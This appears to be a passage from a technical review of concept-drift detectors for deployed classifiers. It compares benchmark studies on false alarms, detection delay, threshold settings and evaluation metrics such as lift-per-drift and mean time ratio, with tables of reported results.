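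Their own results show the same bias. On most of their 11 real data streams, accuracy rose with the number of alarms until the classifier had too little data left to learn from. Two streams are sorted, so neighboring inputs usually belong to the same class. On one of them, which has 40 classes, predicting the previous input's class is right about 90% of the time. A detector that raises alarms constantly does well there because the classifier keeps relearning the current class.

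A proposed correction, lift-per-drift, divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms:

lift-per-drift = (accuracy with the detector − accuracy without it) / number of alarms

Dividing the accuracy gain by the number of alarms has the opposite bias, because it favors detectors that raise few alarms. A detector that gains 10 points with 2 alarms scores 5, while one that gains 20 points with 10 alarms scores 2. The two measures were negatively correlated on seven of the 11 streams. Assis and Souza (2025) propose a score that weighs accuracy against the share of labels used for retraining, which at least penalizes needless alarms. But it still measures how well a model keeps up with the data, which Hinder and colleagues treat as a separate goal from detecting change.

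Counting false alarms directly requires knowing when the data changed, which is unknown for most real streams. An alarm in a weather record may be an error or the first sign of a shift that the researchers overlooked. Only one of the 11 streams that Lukats and colleagues used has both known change points and stable periods between them.

### Tests on images

Rabanser and colleagues avoided the problem by making the changes themselves. They altered two collections of small images with noise, rotation, missing classes and other shifts, and ran every test at the 5% level. The table shows the share of shifts that some of the methods detected, averaged over five random splits of the data.

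| What the test compares | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, one KS test per class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one KS test per pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Output of a classifier trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Predicted classes, chi-squared test | 22% | 46% | 57% |

Class probabilities ranked first, but the ranking is based on alarms raised. Some of the shifts were harmless to the classifier, and detecting those also counted as a success. The top row is therefore not necessarily the best result for an operator who cares only about accuracy.

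Rabanser and colleagues proposed a way to judge whether a shift is harmful. They train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, take the images it most confidently classifies as new, and have someone label them. If the original classifier is much less accurate on these images than on old ones, they consider the shift harmful. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

Two of the alarms turned out to be harmless. In the first, the tests detected a difference between photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of the viewing angles and photographs taken from the other half, but the classifier recognized the objects as well as before. The second came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that is supposed to be split at random into training and test images. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, and those in the test images are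 more open. The difference is hard to see, but a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The check can exaggerate harm because the most unusual images are not a random sample. Suppose 10% of an insurer's claims come from a new product and the classifier gets half of them wrong, while its error on the rest stays at 10%. The total error rises from 10% to 14%, which is within a tolerance of 5 points. But the labelled claims would come mostly from the new product, so their error would be near 50%. Labelling a random sample of recent claims avoids this.

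### Lateness and false alarms in 2022

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared five detectors that track a classifier's mistakes with three label-free detectors that monitor its inputs. The label-free detector EDE applies a statistical test such as KS. The other two, kdqTrees and PCA-kdq, divide the inputs into cells and use one of seven distance formulas to measure how much the shares of inputs across the cells have changed.

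The researchers tested the detectors on three artificial streams, each generated ten times, and two real ones: Australian electricity prices, where the market rules changed on 2 May 1997, and a week of American flights, where the pattern of delays changes on Friday. The table shows the share of unchanged batches that set off an alarm in tests with an abrupt change. ADWIN was the best of the detectors that need labels.

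| Stream | ADWIN | Label-free detectors |
|---|---|---|
| SEA (artificial) | 0% | 10% to 40% |
| AGRAW1 (artificial) | 0% | 32% to 41% |
| AGRAW2 (artificial) | 0% | 15% to 30% |
| Electricity | 0% | 100%, except one at 0% and one that never raised an alarm |
| Flights | 50% or 100%, depending on the classifier | 100%, except two that never raised an alarm |

ADWIN also raised its alarms without delay on all three artificial streams, while several label-free detectors were late on the two AGRAW streams.

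These percentages come from very few batches. Each artificial stream has two batches before the change, so ten versions provide 20. A detector with no false alarms in 20 batches could still raise them on 14% of batches in the long run. The flight data have two unchanged batches, Wednesday and Thursday, so the only possible results are 0%, 50% and 100%.

The figures for the artificial streams also leave out every detector that missed the change in even one of a stream's ten versions. EDE with the KS test, for instance, missed it in 8 of the 10 versions of AGRAW1. This rule removes the least sensitive detectors, which probably also raise the fewest false alarms.

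The "drift" in the flight data is the weekend, which an airline would expect every week. A detector that compares Wednesday with Monday and Tuesday can easily find ordinary differences between weekdays, so the 100% in the last row may come from real but unimportant variation.

When the artificial changes were gradual and took 10,000 inputs or more, the detectors that track mistakes raised false alarms in up to 100% of the unchanged batches, while the false alarm rates of the label-free detectors hardly changed. The streams came from MOA, a software package whose usual method for gradual drift centers the transition on the nominal change point. If the researchers used that method, the "unchanged" batches already contained some of the new data, and many of these alarms were early detections of a real change.

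### Seven fully unsupervised detectors

Lukats and colleagues looked for detectors that never need labels, even before launch. Of the 61 related papers they found, only ten proposed such a detector in enough detail to program it. Seven of these detectors were practical to test, and all seven monitor the input features.

The one stream with usable change points records the wingbeats of insects in a trap whose temperature the experimenters changed five times. The researchers combined three measures into a mean time ratio:

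MTR = (mean time between false alarms / mean delay) × (1 − share of changes missed)

A higher value is better. The table shows the best setting of each detector, with times counted in recordings.

| Detector | How it compares old and new data | Time between false alarms | Delay | Changes missed | MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Trains a classifier to tell them apart | 20,664 | 92 | 60% | 104.6 |
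| BNDM | Tests each feature separately | 4,927 | 146 | 0% | 33.7 |
| SPLL | Fits bell curves to the old data and checks whether the new data are likely | 5,185 | 133 | 20% | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | Groups the data into clusters and tests each cluster | 2,328 | 220 | 0% | 10.6 |
| OCDD | Counts outliers | 3,348 | 340 | 20% | 7.9 |
| IBDD | Measures the average squared difference | 2,451 | 211 | 40% | 7.0 |
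| UDetect | Charts the spread of the features | 1,446 | 248 | 20% | 4.7 |

D3 raised by far the fewest false alarms, but it missed three of the five temperature changes. Its false-alarm figure is also unreliable because the stream has only 52,848 recordings. An average gap of 20,664 recordings means two or three false alarms, and one more would have changed the result considerably. BNDM found every change but raised a false alarm about every 4,900 recordings. An operator who must not miss a change would prefer BNDM.

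Accuracy can be a misleading way to judge a drift detector. IBDD came second to last in this table, yet retraining the classifier after its alarms gave the highest accuracy on the same stream (66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the lowest). The researchers recommend D3, SPLL or IBDD, depending on the measure.

The mean time ratio can also be undefined for the detectors that do best. On an artificial stream with 30 changes, BNDM, D3, SPLL and UDetect found every change but raised too few false alarms for the ratio to be calculated. IBDD had the highest defined ratio, and it raised a false alarm every 629 inputs.

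The results in the table are better than an operator should expect from any of the detectors, because the researchers chose the best of 16 to 72 settings for each detector on the same stream they used to score it. An operator who doesn't know the true change points couldn't choose settings this way.

### The 2026 framework

Cerqueira and colleagues take more care over both problems. They start with seven real datasets, shuffle each one to remove any drift it already contains, and insert one change at a random point in the second half. They repeat this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. When they test on one dataset, they choose each detector's settings using the other six.

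Two of the 14 detectors, ABCD(X) and STUDD, need no labels. ABCD(X) monitors the input features, and STUDD is the student model that imitates the classifier. The table compares their F1 scores on abrupt changes with those of SEED, which tracks the classifier's mistakes and did best overall. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Feature columns swapped | Inputs with high values of one feature removed | One class made rarer | One class relabelled |
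|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| STUDD | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| SEED (needs labels) | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

ABCD(X) probably raised the fewest false alarms of the three, although the scores show this only indirectly. It detected essentially none of the changes in the last two columns. If it had often raised alarms by chance, some would have fallen within the accepted period, so it must have raised almost no alarms at all. It detects the drastic change of swapping a table's columns, but little else. Raising no alarm is correct when a class is relabelled, because the inputs stay the same, but ABCD(X) also missed the removal of about half the values of a feature.

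STUDD uses no labels itself, but it found 41% of the relabelled classes in this benchmark, where the classifier learns from the true label of every input right after predicting it. These labels change the classifier, and STUDD's student model then imitates it less well. An insurer who waits months for labels would not get this signal. Some of the detections may also be luck, because STUDD raises many alarms.

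Its precision for gradual changes was between 6% and 10%. The accepted period covers about 11% of a stream on average, so alarms at random moments would be about as precise. Even SEED reached only 9% to 33%. With one change per stream, precision depends heavily on the length of the accepted period, and it would be far lower for a deployed model that changes once a year.

The original study of STUDD, which shares several authors with the new framework, evaluated the detector by how well a model performed after retraining. Cerqueira and colleagues now criticize that approach because the result depends on both the detector's quality and the model's ability to adapt.

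Shuffling the data also removes daily cycles and bursts, so the benchmark can't show how often ordinary variation would set off each detector.

### Thresholds explain many of the conflicts

Two detectors that track mistakes, DDM and ADWIN, have results that are hard to reconcile across studies. DDM missed the change in every version of the three artificial streams in the 2022 comparison. In Oda's tests, which include a similar SEA stream, it missed only 5% of the changes but raised false alarms in 65% of runs. ADWIN raised no false alarms on the artificial streams in the 2022 comparison, but it raised them in 18% of runs in Oda's tests and 0.9% of runs in Farran's, which used shorter streams. The 2022 comparison used the best settings its researchers could find, while Oda and Farran used the software's defaults.

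Oda also repeated the comparison after adjusting each detector on unchanged streams until it raised no false alarms. DDM and its variant EDDM raised false alarms at every setting. Page–Hinkley raised none, but with a threshold so high that it missed every change in the SEA streams. ADWIN missed 60% of them. D3, the only label-free detector in this comparison, raised no false alarms even at its default setting. It detected a shift in the inputs within 1,000 samples but missed every change that affected only the labels.

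This comparison is fairer than one at default settings, but zero alarms on a few streams is a crude target. It would be better to set every detector to the same average run length, as Cobb and colleagues did for their thresholds, and then compare delays.

Unmatched thresholds may also explain why MD3 did well in its inventors' tests but badly in the 2018 comparison by Yu and colleagues. Batch size can change a ranking too, as in Singh's counts for adversarial validation, a method closely related to D3.

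Across the studies, the label-free detectors with the fewest false alarms, D3 and ABCD(X), also miss many changes. The four benchmarks provide little evidence about false alarms from detectors that watch a classifier's scores, because only Rabanser and colleagues tested any, and they ranked them by detections.

### Alarms from real deployments

None of these four comparisons used alarms from a model in service. The month of monitoring at IBM comes closest, but it included no failures, so it can't be used to rank detectors. The long survey of language-model endpoints can't be used for this either, because it had no confirmed changes to check its alarms against.

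Interviews with engineers suggest how common the problem is but don't measure it. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier account of the interviews by Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, false alerts were the most frequently discussed difficulty with monitoring. Engineers dreaded their on-call shifts, which lasted 7 or 14 days. False alerts also led teams to keep many old model versions and simple rules to fall back on, which gave worse predictions than the model they replaced. Benchmarks leave out this effect.

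The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues counts 15 sources that report problems with alert quality and the choice of thresholds, and 19 that offer some remedy. Ten report that it is difficult to connect monitoring to business results, but only three address the problem. Without that connection, a company can count the alarms in its log, but it needs labels from both alarms and quiet periods to tell how many were false.
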